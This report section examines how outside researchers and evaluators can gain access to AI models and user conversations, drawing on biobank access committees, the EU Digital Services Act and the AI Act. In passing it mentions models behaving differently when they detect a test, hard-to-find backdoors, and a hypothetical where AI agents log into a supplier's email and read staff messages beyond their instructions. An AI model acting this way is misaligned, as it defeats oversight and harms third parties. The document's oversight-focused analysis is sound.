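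Casper and colleagues made the stronger case the following year, arguing that black-box access, which means querying a model and reading its answers, can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out. They give the example of an auditor who worries that a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. Testing many prompts might turn up no flattery, but it would be much better evidence that the model doesn't adapt if a classifier trained on its internals couldn't tell whether a user had revealed themselves to be conservative or liberal. They also call for "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, documentation and the company's own test results, because a model's internals don't show how people built it.

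*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Black-box access carries fewer risks, works on any kind of model, and tests the system's actual behaviour. The last advantage has weakened because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Black-box access is still the right choice for studying how a product responds to particular prompts, as Nepal and colleagues did with scripted crisis conversations.

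### The 2026 taxonomy

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition. It separates access to the model, information about it, and time to work, then combines these into three access levels (AL).

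| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, including to versions without safety training, with filters off and unedited reasoning visible | Adds log-probabilities, filter responses and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Adds activations, full access to filters and fine-tuning towards any objective |
| Information | System prompt, topics in and out of the training data, how filters work, brief statements about internal tests | Adds tool configurations and detailed test methods | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
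| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues match these access levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, and they expect it to change. They think companies could offer AL2 now with existing safeguards.

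Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Longer evaluations take more of the company's staff time and may delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results describe a version nobody will use.

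Each kind of information also involves a trade-off. With the system prompt, evaluators can tell whether a model couldn't answer a dangerous question or had been told not to. With transcripts of the company's own tests, they can catch a misleading result, but the transcripts may contain details about pathogens or ways around the safeguards.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, log-probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, which helps when time is short. But this substitution has limits. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find through queries, even with the full training data. Extensive documentation is also of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read it.

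The taxonomy is weakest in its advice on when to use each level. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for models that pose low risk, but someone must first establish that the risk is low, and AL1 is the level most likely to miss a hidden ability. Choosing the level by the research question avoids this circularity. The taxonomy also covers only tests for dangerous capabilities and has no levels for access to users' conversations, so it could settle only part of requests A, B and C.

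The labels already mean different things in different papers. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts AL1 to AL3 but moves unedited reasoning from AL1 to AL2. An access agreement should therefore list what the researcher may do.

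### What evaluators get now

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, publicly known outside audits of leading private models had involved only queries and limited documentation. Evaluators now get more access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

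In the autumn, some companies began to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months at OpenAI to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project, in which Transluce staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. This work depends more on access to the tests and their results than on access to the model weights.

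OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the company's pilot program appears much more restrictive. Narrow access is reasonable for a narrow question, but researchers can't use it to judge the company's safety overall.

According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. That may be changing, since Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, specialises in models' internals.

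The stage of development at which evaluators get access matters as well as the depth of that access. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing the final version before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Even full access to that version would not have been enough.

### Theft, leaks and compromised evaluators

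Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts to rate the security risks of different kinds of model access. Google supported the project, and the authors call the ratings indicative. They found some risk in every kind of access. They gave ordinary queries one of the lowest overall ratings but a high one for jailbreaks. They rated permission to read a model's internals high for theft and accidental exposure. They rated permission to change a model the riskiest, because someone could insert a backdoor that affects every later user. A company can avoid most of that danger by giving researchers a separate copy that no customer uses.

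The closest precedent for model weights leaking through a research programme is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and its weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta had vetted the recipients but could not control their copies. UK Biobank had the same weakness while it let research teams download its data.

Secrets can also leak through carelessness. A contractor for Anthropic left a folder open to the public that listed which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. There was no evidence that anyone had misused the list. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. But Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

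Attackers could use an honest evaluator's account to steal data, especially if the account still works after the project ends. Google reported a similar attack in August 2025, in which attackers stole login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many businesses had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used them to copy large amounts of data. Hurel and colleagues recommend checking an evaluator's security before granting access, requiring hardware security keys, and making accounts expire automatically.

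Their ratings don't cover users' conversations, so a company would have to do its own analysis to decide how much access to give to its logs. Biobanks have more relevant experience with this kind of analysis than AI evaluators do.

### How a model can expose personal data

A researcher who studies a model without opening user logs may still come across personal data, because models memorise some of their training text. Hurel and colleagues cite experiments in which Nicholas Carlini and others recovered memorised names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Companies also train on conversations from users who have allowed it, so a model could memorise part of a private chat. Removing names from the logs that researchers see would not remove any that the model has already memorised.

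More access makes memorised text easier to find. With log-probabilities, a researcher can test a guess at someone's phone number. If the model gives that number a far higher probability than similar numbers after the person's name, the name and number probably appeared together in the training data. Fine-tuning might undo training that keeps the model from reproducing such details. If the weights leak, the company can't filter the output of the leaked copies or correct what they have memorised.

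Activations are a more direct risk when they come from real prompts. A language model begins by turning each word or part of a word into a fixed list of numbers from a table, and anyone who has the table can turn the numbers back into text. Later layers mix this information together, but much of it survives, which is why probes work. The classifier in Casper and colleagues' flattery example would detect a user's politics. This is a harmless test of the model when the prompts are invented, but with real prompts it would extract users' political opinions, which GDPR treats as sensitive.

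Activations from users' prompts need the same protection as the conversations they come from. Activations from prompts that researchers wrote need protection mainly because of what they reveal about the model.

### Where the three requests fit

| Request | User data | Model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: how often users in crisis get harmful replies | Answers to submitted questions, plus record-level access to conversations whose users agreed to it | No special access | The rate has to come from a random sample, and someone has to read conversations to check the counting |
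| B: why agents acted outside their instructions | Record-level data in a secure environment, including the incident file | Queries to the exact version involved, with its unedited reasoning | The explanation may lie in a single step, and investigators need to rerun the model to test it |
| C: whether a probe works on real prompts | Answers to submitted questions, in the form of scores, plus a labelled sample | Activations, read only by the company's systems | The probe needs the activations, but the researcher doesn't need to see them |

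Request C can stay at a low level of user-data access because, as Bucknall and Trager note, researchers can train a probe on activations without seeing the exact values. If the probe fails and the researcher wants to know why, scores will no longer be enough. The request should then move up to record-level access for the conversations the probe got wrong, provided those users have agreed.

Request B is the most likely to need more access than the table allows. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't rerun the main model to test their explanations. Investigators with access to the right model might still find that its written reasoning doesn't explain what it did, which would give them a good case for access to its activations. If they suspect that the company has given them incomplete records, they need full internal access, because they can't tell from an extract what the company left out.

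## How an access committee judges an application

At biobanks, access committees decide whether to grant researchers the access they request. Their hardest task has been applying phrases such as "in the public interest" to real applicants.

### An application to UK Biobank

UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022) broadly describes how the system worked until the breach of April 2026, after which UK Biobank began to tighten its checks. All applicants, from British universities to foreign drug companies, face the same test. They must be bona fide researchers who want the data for health-related research in the public interest.

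For the background check, each researcher registers with a CV and a list of peer-reviewed papers, and staff confirm their identity and job. Under UK Biobank's *International Sanctions Policy*, staff also screen the researcher and the institution against British, American and EU sanctions.

The lead researcher then applies. UK Biobank's current form has fields for a lay summary of up to 4,000 characters, up to six keywords and a statement of conflicts of interest. Applicants must also state whether their results might be contentious. The 2022 procedures also called for an overview of the methods, which has no separate field on the current form. *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026), by the British medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, complains that the public version of the form shrank from three and a half pages to one in 2025, and argues that nobody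 can weigh information that the form doesn't collect. By comparison, applications for NHS England's data can run to tens of pages.

One team of staff checks that the application is complete, and a scientific team judges it against the test. Staff don't second-guess the science unless a proposal looks "untenable, absurd or unethical". Aims can be broad, but an application to study "anything about everything" will fail. The scientific team can then approve the application and list it for the access committee's information, return it for changes, or send it to the committee, either with a recommendation to refuse or because it raises a new or contentious issue. Requests for blood samples or for fresh contact with participants always go to the committee, because samples can run out and participants can tire of being contacted.

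The committee meets every quarter. A member of UK Biobank's board chairs it, at least one other board member sits on it, and an ethicist from the University of Oxford attends. If the members can't all agree, the board decides.

A successful applicant has 90 days to sign the contract and pay. Fees are meant to cover costs, and students pay a reduced £500 plus tax. Researchers can extend the initial three-year term repeatedly, by up to three years at a time, if they pay, file their reports and are still doing the research. A refused applicant has three months to ask for reconsideration by the same committee or the board. If that fails, the applicant can't submit the same proposal again for a year.

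Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Quick Guide* (2020) put the whole process at about 19 weeks and reported a goal of 12 weeks by the end of that year. UK Biobank now reports an average of 15 weeks from application to data.

The committee is therefore mainly a backstop. It can query any application on its list, but it studies a hard case closely only if the staff recognise that the case is hard, or the applicant does when answering the question about contentious results.

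### Who decides elsewhere

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a large archive of genetic and health data from many studies. According to NIH's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data*, an official at the researcher's own institution has to approve each request before NIH sees it, which makes the institution answerable from the start. The NIH committee responsible for the dataset then checks the request against the dataset's restrictions. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* explains that a committee may ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or if the research might stigmatise a group, which was one of the Havasupai's complaints.

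In a federated archive, the institution that controls a dataset decides who may use it, even though another organisation stores the data. GHGA, a German archive of human genomes, forwards each request to the controlling institution, whose committee decides. Local control lets each institution keep its promises to its own patients, but it also means that rules differ between institutions. University Health Network's *Policy for processing data access requests*, from a Canadian hospital group, allows only academic, non-profit and government researchers, which excludes companies that UK Biobank would consider. *A FAIR guide for data providers to maximise sharing* describes the lack of common standards as a huge burden for anyone who needs data from several studies.

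AI research would have the same problem. A team comparing how four companies' chatbots respond to users in crisis would have to satisfy four committees, and one refusal could spoil the comparison. The companies could at least share an application form and accept each other's checks on researchers' identities.

### How well committees perform

There is little evidence on how access committees judge applications. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey of 35 members of genomic access committees around the world, conducted between March and June 2022. Of those who gave a decision time, 36% said their committee took less than a week and 27% said it took about a month or longer. The most common cause of delay was an incomplete application, which 71% mentioned, and 34% mentioned checking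 who the researcher was.

Among committee members, 57% said their committee received fewer than ten new requests a month, while 17% said it received more than 100. For 71%, committee work wasn't in their job description.

The survey also gives reason to doubt that committees are consistent. Among members, 41% said their committee needed a unanimous vote, 41% said a majority was enough, and 15% said the chair decided. Disagreements within the committee about what the data's terms allowed were blamed for delays by 29%, but 37% said their committee rarely or never looked at the original consent form, where one would expect to find those terms.

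These are the impressions of a small group, and some members may have been describing the same committee. Lawson and colleagues did not give different committees the same application, which would have tested consistency directly. They report no approval rates, which would be hard to interpret because a committee can keep returning a weak application instead of refusing it. They also don't report what training the members had. Most members (82%) said their committee had written procedures, but 44% had served for two years or less.

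Researchers wait much longer than the committees' decision times suggest. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports that committee decisions took a median of 28 days and a mean of 40. The target was 28 days, so up to half the decisions missed it. *Population Data BC*, which describes a Canadian service that links health records, gives a wait of four to six months from request to access. Of the 80 researchers in *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* who had used dbGaP, 37.5% got their first data in under three months and another 37.5% in three to four months. One researcher complained in NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management* that the National Cancer Institute's committee was taking two months to answer, though it had promised 21 business days in its charter and several other committees answered within three.

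The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which develops standards for sharing genomic data, has tried to make committees more alike. Its *Data Access Committee Guiding Principles and Procedural Standards Policy* starts from the view that strict committees hold back research and lax ones endanger privacy and trust. The policy asks committees to check that each proposed use matches what participants agreed to, and labels its standards "essential" or "desired". GA4GH describes three possible outcomes: approval, a request for clarification, or rejection. Three of the survey's four authors led the group that developed the policy, so they were not neutral about the need for one. Their case for standard forms is still convincing because many delays began with incomplete forms, but committees that follow the same steps can still disagree about what the public interest is.

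### Disputed approvals

In late 2023, The Observer's *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* reported that UK Biobank had let insurance companies use its data. When the project was announced in 2002, it promised that insurers would get no data, even anonymised, and its website repeated this promise until February 2006. Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers' knowledge* quotes a statement by Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, calling the article "extremely misleading". Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies* reports that he also said UK Biobank had been "meticulously transparent" with participants.

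UK Biobank had a point about consent, because its main recruitment began in 2007, after the promise had disappeared from the website, and participants agreed to commercial use. It was harder to argue that insurance research served the public interest, since an insurer might learn something useful about disease risk and then use it to charge some people more. In *Asserting the public interest in health data*, Metcalf and Sadowski dispute both that claim and UK Biobank's claim that de-identification protects participants from discrimination. De-identification can't protect non-participants, because an insurer could use a model built from participants' records to price anybody's policy.

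In January 2025, after advice from participants and ethicists, the access committee decided to stop approving insurance companies. UK Biobank says it had previously treated them like other researchers because they may do valid health research. The public-interest test hadn't settled whether to approve insurers, since UK Biobank first accepted them and later excluded them under the same test. It could have asked participants about this before approving any insurer.

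The race-science dispute was mainly about facts. In October 2024 The Guardian reported, based partly on undercover recordings, that a far-right network had obtained UK Biobank data. UK Biobank replied in *A message to our participants* (2024) that it had never approved any of the people named and had blocked the group because its members were not bona fide researchers. A search of the internet and dark web had found nothing. UK Biobank's analysts thought the group was probably using published summary data, partly because the transcript mentioned a file type that it doesn't use.

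If that is right, the committee did its job, and no committee could have prevented the misuse, since anyone can download published summaries. But the committee had kept the group out by judging its members. If a researcher with a good publication record proposed similar work, the committee would have to judge the project. UK Biobank now says in its guidance that research in the public interest must avoid harm, including reinforcing harmful stereotypes about particular groups. Reviewers can apply that standard, but they still have to decide when a finding about a group becomes a stereotype.

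When the Guardian's story appeared, outsiders also couldn't check UK Biobank's account against a current list of projects. According to medConfidential, UK Biobank added no new approvals to its public list from July 2024 until mid-2025.

"Bona fide" can be just as vague. medConfidential looked up a handful of approved applicants and found one, Flying Troika, that advertised AI services to industries including finance and insurance and listed offices in 13 cities. Company records showed two employees and a registered address at a house in California. This doesn't prove misuse, since a two-person company can do honest research. The public list didn't show whether the company had downloaded any data, so medConfidential couldn't tell how much the approval mattered.

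Few participants withdrew over these stories. UK Biobank counts 31 withdrawals after the reports about insurers and 166 after the reports about researchers in China. But withdrawal is a drastic way to object, and participants had no formal way to challenge a single approval.

### A procedure for AI companies

An AI company's committee could have nine voting members: three users, two safety researchers, a privacy specialist, a security specialist, a research ethicist and a statistician. Company engineers would explain what is technically possible but not vote. In *Controlled Access under Review*, Shabani, Dyke and colleagues (2015) warn that data producers who help run access committees may have reasons to withhold data. A company under study has stronger reasons to do so.

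Giving users votes has a precedent. Our Future Health's *The Access Board* describes a board of experts, members of the public and participants that oversees access at another large British health study. An AI company could invite a random sample of account holders to serve, which would bring in people who don't already have strong views about AI. All members need paid time and training. Before they vote on real applications, they should practise on old or invented ones and compare their decisions.

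Applicants would submit:

- the question, and what finding would change their minds
- the data and model access they want, and why less would not be enough
- everyone who will see the data, with their employers, funders and conflicts of interest
- what they plan to take out and publish
- who could be harmed, including people mentioned in conversations
- what they will do if they find a user in danger or a serious flaw in the model

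This is more than UK Biobank requires. Most of its researchers request data on all participants, whereas NIHR BioResource (2026), another British health research resource, releases only the minimum a project needs. The stricter rule suits conversations better. The committee should also check that the study can answer its question, because a badly designed study would expose people's conversations without answering it.

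*Data Access Committees* argues that access committees should not copy research ethics boards, because they approve the use of existing data, not new experiments on people. That is reasonable at UK Biobank, where the biobank's own ethics approval covers projects. An independent AI evaluator may have no ethics board, so the committee should do a short ethics review itself if nobody else has done one.

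The company should publish the grounds for refusal in advance. The committee could refuse a project if it falls outside what users were told, if less access would be enough, if the applicant's identity or funding can't be verified, if the study design can't answer the research question, or if no conditions would reduce a serious risk enough. It must never refuse a project because the study might embarrass the company. The committee should also decide in advance how to treat rival AI companies, insurers, advertisers and police forces, so that it doesn't have to change its policy after press coverage. Our Future Health's *Eligible Organisations Policy* (2026) is a model for this because it sets rules for organisations in a separate document.

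Our Future Health's *Apply to access the data* promises a decision on each study within 60 days. AI companies should be faster because they replace their models so often. A committee that meets quarterly, as UK Biobank's does, could easily approve a study of a model that the company has just withdrawn. *The governance structure for data access in the DIRECT consortium* describes a better arrangement, from a European medical project. A small executive group approved simple requests immediately and passed harder ones to the full committee and, if necessary, to the management board. An AI version might look like this:

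| Route | Who decides | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | The committee's staff, under its written rules | 10 working days | Running a probe on real prompts and returning only scores |
| Full | The whole committee | 30 days | A first request to read users' conversations |
| Urgent | Three members on call, including a user | 3 working days | Agents that have just broken into another company's systems |
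| Appeal | People who took no part in the first decision | 20 working days | A refusal, or an approval that a user member challenges |

The clock would start when the application is complete, and staff would have two working days to point out anything missing.

A request would be urgent if serious harm may be continuing or if evidence is about to disappear. A conference deadline would not make a request urgent. Companies delete some logs after 30 days, so staff should order the company to preserve the relevant records as soon as an urgent request arrives. The order should be narrow and lapse if the panel refuses the request, since some of the records may be chats that users have deleted. The researcher who complained to NIH suggested granting temporary access when waits become too long. Temporary access to conversations would be safe only inside a secure environment, because nobody can take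 back a copy that has left it.

A fresh panel for appeals would be fairer than UK Biobank's arrangement. The panel should also hear challenges to approvals, which would give user members more influence than a single vote does.

The public register should list every decision with its reasons, the type of access, the conditions, the time taken and the end date. It should include refusals, but without the applicant's name if the applicant prefers. Entries about an unfixed security flaw could appear later, with the delay noted. Outsiders could then calculate approval rates. The committee could measure its own consistency by occasionally giving the same application to two panels that don't confer.

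### Request B before the committee

Suppose a delivery firm told its AI agents to correct supplier addresses, and the agents instead logged in to a supplier's email system and read staff messages. Three investigators from a non-profit evaluator want to know why. The firm's contract with the AI company permits an outside investigation after a serious incident.

Staff order the company to preserve the records on the day the request arrives, and the urgent panel meets two days later. The security member asks whether the agents' records contain working passwords. They do, so the supplier must change those passwords before the investigators start. The user member asks about the supplier's employees, who never gave consent. Their emails have to stay in the records, but the investigators agree to read them only in a secure environment and to quote one only if it helps to explain what the agents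 did. Before the investigators start, the company removes sensitive details, such as an employee's illness, and marks each place where it removed something.

The panel approves 30 days of access to the incident file, the exact version of the model and the full records of the six runs named in the application. The only condition is that the investigators may not open any other run without permission. To help them identify other runs they may need, the company must give them an index of every run by the firm's agents in the previous month, showing the times and the tools used but none of the content. If the index shows that another agent contacted the same email system a week earlier, the investigators can ask for that run, and a panel member must answer within one working day.

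The condition protects people whose messages are unrelated to the incident, while giving the investigators more freedom than those in the Hugging Face case, who had to agree their seven questions in advance. The AI company could still leave a run out of the index, but the investigators can look for gaps by comparing the index with the supplier's server logs, which record every login whether or not the AI company reports it.

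## Who should decide when the company is the one being studied

An AI company that sets up an access committee also appoints its members, pays its staff and controls the data. If a study might embarrass the company, the company can obstruct it in several ways that no public register would list as a refusal. Suppose the committee approves a request to measure how often users in crisis receive harmful replies. The company could say its engineers are busy until the spring, by which time it will have withdrawn the model. It could also narrow the sample to one country, or give the committee so little money that applications pile up.

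Social media companies have made it hard for outside researchers to study them. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, mention X's high fees for data access, Meta's closure of its research tool CrowdTangle, and TikTok's incomplete and buggy research interface. AI companies have even more control over access, because people need an account to use a chatbot and its replies aren't public. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes, and that people without connections might never hear back.

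That evidence comes from informal discussions, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a backlog may explain some of the silence. But outsiders can't tell a backlog from a deliberate delay, so even an honest company has a reason to let someone else decide.

### Research with the company's permission

The best-known collaboration between a platform and outside academics studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta, then called Facebook, chose two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to lead the outside team, and they chose 15 more academics. In one experiment, some consenting users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. This barely changed their political attitudes.

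Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project, judged the research rigorous. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023 and advised against using it as a model. Only Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics relied on them to explain what data existed, so they couldn't ask for datasets they didn't know about.

The academics pointed to the terms they had negotiated. They took no pay from Meta, registered their plans before analysing the data, and had the final say over the content of their papers. Meta could ask for changes only for privacy or legal reasons. These terms made it hard for Meta to suppress a result, but they didn't answer Wagner's main objection, which was that Meta had decided to allow the study and could decide never to allow another.

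In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also found that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, which cut users' exposure to untrustworthy news by about a quarter. The experiment had therefore compared the time-ordered feed with a version of the ordinary feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual. The original researchers stood by their results as a description of the feed at that time. Both sides may be right, but anyone who took the results to describe Facebook in a normal month would have been misled. An AI company could cause the same problem, even unintentionally, by tightening its crisis safeguards in the month from which it draws researchers' sample.

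### An intermediary that had to wait for the data

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One in 2018 so that Facebook would not choose which researchers used its data. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data the company held and decide what to request. Other researchers would then apply to the Social Science Research Council, a non-profit that organised peer review. Charitable foundations paid for the research, and Facebook had no right to approve papers before publication.

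By April 2019 the commission and the reviewers had selected more than 60 researchers. But Facebook was far behind on providing the data, mainly because of privacy concerns, and that August the foundations threatened to pull out. Facebook released the main dataset in February 2020, with random noise added to protect users. It covered how people had seen and shared about 38 million web links.

The data also omitted about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leanings the company couldn't determine. Researchers used the dataset for a year and a half before Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed in 2021 that it didn't match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook called the omission a technical error and apologised.

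The error could ruin a study even if it was accidental. People with no clear political leaning probably share different links from committed partisans, so leaving them out would distort almost any finding about political news. Independent selection couldn't prevent this, because Facebook still prepared the data. Persily later argued that the law should compel platforms to share data, and he drafted a US bill to do so. The EU was the first to pass such a law.

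### A regulator as gatekeeper

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets national regulators order a company to give researchers data that it hasn't made public. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to elections, minors or users' mental well-being. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) fills in the procedure:

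1. Researchers apply through an EU website, either to the regulator in the country where the company is established or to the one in their own country, which gives an opinion and passes the application on.
2. The regulator in the company's country decides within 80 working days, or explains why it needs longer.
3. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which states what data the researchers should get, by when, and under what security conditions.
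4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has another 15 days to respond.
5. A company that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, which must start within 20 working days and end within 40 more.

Applicants must show that they belong to a research organisation and have no commercial interest in the project. They must also disclose their funding, explain why they need the data and how they will protect it, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

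According to *Art. 40 DSA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the article, the company can object only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously weaken its security or its protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It can't object because the research might embarrass it, and when it does object, it must propose another way to provide access. The European Commission says commercial concerns may justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal.

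The regulator can refuse mediation, and the mediator can't overrule the regulator. The company pays for the mediation and can go to court at any point. According to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, if a company in Ireland thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all, it may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, which has tight deadlines. The delegated regulation gives rejected researchers no equivalent right to mediation, so they would have to go to court.

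Two other rules would help AI researchers. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, which addresses Wagner's point that outsiders don't know what to ask for. A reasoned request also gives the company a legal basis under GDPR for sharing personal data, including sensitive data, so request A would no longer depend on the company's own balancing of interests. The researchers would still need their own legal basis for using the data.

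### The first year of Article 40

The system opened in late October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Four months later, no application had been approved, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Weller also called the companies' data catalogues superficial.

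In the one conflicting report, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in early September that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, was already using its access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. AlgorithmWatch had certainly applied for access in the week the rules took effect, but Weller's talk came 12 days after that article, so the application was probably still pending.

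Goanta and Iamnitchi report that they and a colleague applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. After about 80 working days, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria. They had failed even to prove that they worked at universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but that regulator's assessment was only advisory.

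Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame because they applied before most of the guidance came out. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A small AI safety group may have none of these people, and it may not be eligible if it also campaigns or an AI company pays it for evaluations.

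Article 40 also covers publicly accessible data, but researchers apply to the company itself for access. The Commission fined X €40 million for interpreting the eligibility rules too narrowly, reviewing applications badly, setting quotas too low and banning researchers from collecting the data themselves, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access*. Tech Policy Press' *How researchers won a legal fight to access X’s data* describes a Berlin ruling that researchers can sue in the country where they are based over access to public data.

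The regulators' record so far is hardly better, since they had approved nobody in almost 11 months. But they were applying new rules, and they have no reason to hide what a study might find. Delay is a more lasting problem, because although the first 80 working days are about as long as UK Biobank's average of 15 weeks from application to data, a company could add roughly 17 weeks by using every later step.

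### Whether Article 40 covers chatbots

ChatGPT is covered, at least in part. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it became the first AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules on August 31, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes it as a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Requests for its data will go to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which is responsible for all the large platforms and search engines established in Ireland, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

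The designation is based on ChatGPT's search feature, which 159.1 million people in the EU use. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled whether the rest of the chat function counts too. They suggest it could be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Request A may depend on the answer, because someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts usually isn't searching the web. The August decision also didn't include Claude or Google's Gemini app, so a team comparing several chatbots would still need other companies' permission.

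Article 40 is less suited to the other requests. Request B, to find out why agents acted outside their instructions, can't wait 80 working days, and an agent editing a customer's files probably isn't part of a search engine. Request C, to test a probe on real prompts, requires the model's activations. The delegated regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include users' interactions, content moderation systems and the results of feature tests, but not activations or weights. The list isn't exhaustive, so a researcher could still request activations.

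### Inspection under the AI Act

Since August 2026, Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act have let the Commission inspect general-purpose AI models directly. The Commission can demand documents and information from developers, and can evaluate a model itself if the documents don't show whether the company is complying with the law, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access through the company's API or other technical means, including source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

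This is the strongest power available for request B, since inspectors don't need the company's consent and could ask to rerun the exact model involved. But the experts work for the Commission, answering its questions under confidentiality rules that limit what they can publish. No outside researcher can apply to use the power. A researcher could at most try to persuade the Act's scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to a risk. The Act doesn't specify whether inspectors can read users' conversations, although the power to demand information needed to check compliance may cover some logs.

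Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) pointed out in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* that the Act set no minimum conditions for outside research. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, now sets some. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find qualified evaluators after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

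After release, signatories also agree to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including some with few safeguards. They must publish their criteria for judging applications, but they still choose the evaluators. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a company has kept its commitments, but that is different from hearing an appeal from an evaluator the company rejected.

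### An independent custodian

Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed six AI developers in 2024 and found that all the access programmes let the developer decide who got access. This lets a company favour research that suits its own priorities or threatens its business less. They recommended that policymakers create an independently mediated programme, but saw this as a long-term goal that would probably require new policy.

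UK Biobank is a rough precedent because it is an intermediary between the NHS, which produces many of its medical records, and the researchers who use them. An AI equivalent could accept applications, choose the researchers and run the computing system where they work. The DSA already allows part of this, because a regulator can have researchers work in a secure environment run by a third party.

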